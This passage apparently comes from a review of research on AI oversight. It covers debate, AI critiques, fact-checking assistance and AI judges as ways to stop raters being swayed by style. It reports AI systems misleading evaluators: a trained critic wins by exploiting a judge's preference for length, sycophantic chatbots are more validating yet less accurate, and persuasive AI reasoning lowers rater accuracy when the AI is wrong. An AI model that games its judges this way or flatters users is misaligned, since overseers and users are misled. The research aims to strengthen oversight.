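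In Lang and Forré's example of this ambiguity, an evaluator never notices security flaws, so the feedback can't show whether flaws are good or bad, and a reward that favours them fits the feedback perfectly. Adding one program whose flaw the evaluator does notice can settle the question, as long as the developers know what the evaluator noticed in each program. Similarly, raters' choices are more informative if the raters can check some of the answers. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate human beliefs, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

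### Debate before a human judge

Another approach is to give the evaluator more evidence. In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, so each side has a reason to expose the other's false claims. If the same model argues both sides, their arguments will probably sound alike, so the judge has less chance to choose by style.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the correct side about half the time. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to the adviser.

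Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in 50.7% of sessions when a single adviser argued against it. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched in 74.7% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right one. Arguing for the right answer seems to have given the adviser some advantage, although judges may also have been less sure of their wrong answers to begin with.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while judges with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group also started lower. Based on the percentages, there were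 about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgements of several people who had read the debates. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

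These experiments didn't vary the debaters' style, so they can't show how much the judges responded to style rather than evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) varied style in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, be longer, contain fallacies or exploit first impressions. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

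The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for jargon (7.2 points) and length (11.1 points) were not significant on their own. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so that change wasn't purely stylistic. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary differences in style may have smaller effects.

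Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People who are better at such puzzles may pay more attention to physical evidence, so this doesn't prove that directing judges towards it would help. Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%). But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the stories in which the truth came first may have been easier.

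Style therefore influences judges even when an opponent can reply. Training makes this worse because it rewards debaters for whatever sways the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them before the weaker AI judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic. Accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The limit also left the critic less room to explain a real error.

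### Critiques, evidence and AI judges

An AI can also help by writing a critique that points out errors in an answer. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues, in which AI critiques of code with naturally occurring errors were preferred to human critiques in 63% of comparisons. The AI critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone. Because the 63% figure measures preference, the AI critiques may have won partly on style.

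Counting errors is more informative. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers confirmed 83.2% of the 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in published papers. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes the researchers had inserted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information.

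A critic that misses an error can make people miss it too. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games. When the AI assistant had overlooked a defect, people using it were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for people working alone. The assisted group's figure rose to 35.7% when they also had detailed information about defects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that an evaluator who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The style of a critique can also sway the evaluator, just as the style of the original answer can.

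Another method is to check an answer in small pieces. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge the accuracy of single sentences written by Gemini. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups of participants saw different parts of this output.

On 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw only the search results and quotations, not the assistant's verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. When the verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people working alone (64.0% against 61.5%).

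Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong, so the overall benefit disappeared. People who saw two versions of the output arguing for opposite verdicts didn't over-rely on either, but they gained nothing.

This is some of the best evidence that giving raters the sources without the AI's argument is a practical defence against persuasive AI text. Jain and colleagues removed the argument's content along with its wording, so this isn't a clean test of style. Once raters had more practice, the quotations also no longer helped significantly, and the full output, including the AI's stated confidence, made raters less accurate.

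AI judges can replace people altogether. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people judged whether texts contained fallacies, and different groups saw different labels for who had written them. The paper found that such labels biased people more than they biased language models, so an AI judge may be less prone to a source-label effect. But it can have style preferences that people don't share, as shown by the reward models that scored jargon higher.

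AI judges' accuracy also varies. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for an AI judge without a persona. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that AI judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. This mistake made up at least 70% of their errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats. When only one side argued, the judges tended to accept a plausible story, much as people do.

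### Changing the rater's task

Developers could also ask raters to mark accuracy separately from overall preference. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a highly sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one on questions that contained a misconception. An AI judge found the highly sycophantic chatbot more validating in 90% of trials but more accurate in only 23%, while the other was more accurate in 68%. A human annotator mostly agreed. A single overall preference would not have shown that the more validating chatbot was usually less accurate.

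Separate marks let developers give more weight to errors that raters notice, but they can't reveal errors that raters miss. Wen and colleagues asked only about correctness and paid for accuracy, and evaluators still accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who were specifically looking for errors missed most of them when the text was assertive.

Rewriting both answers in the same style would address the cause more directly. Developers would have to match the wording as well as the layout, because the programmers who compared answers from ChatGPT and Stack Overflow could usually identify ChatGPT's even when the formatting was identical. The matched rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues show that a language model can produce style-matched text in bulk, but they don't show whether raters choose correct answers more often when the styles match.

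A test would give some raters the original pairs and others the rewritten pairs, and compare how often each group chose the correct answer. The researchers would have to check that the rewriting model hadn't fixed or introduced any errors. The rewrites would also have to keep honest expressions of doubt, which helped people judge answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Raters still need to see the originals when researchers want to know which answer they would rather receive.

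Developers could plant errors in answers to see which ones raters miss. *To Err Is Human* and Litvak used planted errors to test AI critics, and the same method works for people. If raters accept more wrong answers in machine-like style than in plain style, the difference measures how much the style misleads them. Because the developers know which answers are wrong, this measurement would help them estimate the belief term in Lang and Forré's model. They also wouldn't have to decide in advance that a style is bad, as they do with the counterfactual pairs used to retrain reward models.

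Raters who know about the planted errors might reject more answers overall, so the test also needs correct ones. For the preregistered experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), participants read one of several briefings, or none, and then rated 7 true and 13 false claims. Including both kinds makes it possible to distinguish better judgement from general suspicion. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. After RLHF, Wen and colleagues' programming model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually look for, so a test based on common mistakes would overstate how well the evaluators catch the model's errors.

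Using experts should reduce reliance on style if they can check the answer in the time available. But evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study already had relevant experience, and the experts in MultiPref liked formatting and formal language only slightly less than non-experts did. Practice at checking may matter as much as general expertise. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third, a bigger gain than any form of assistance produced overall.

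Experts' time is expensive, so developers need to decide which answers to send them. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and sent the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences to people, who could see the quotations. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, with this method nobody checks the sentences on which the AI is confident but wrong.
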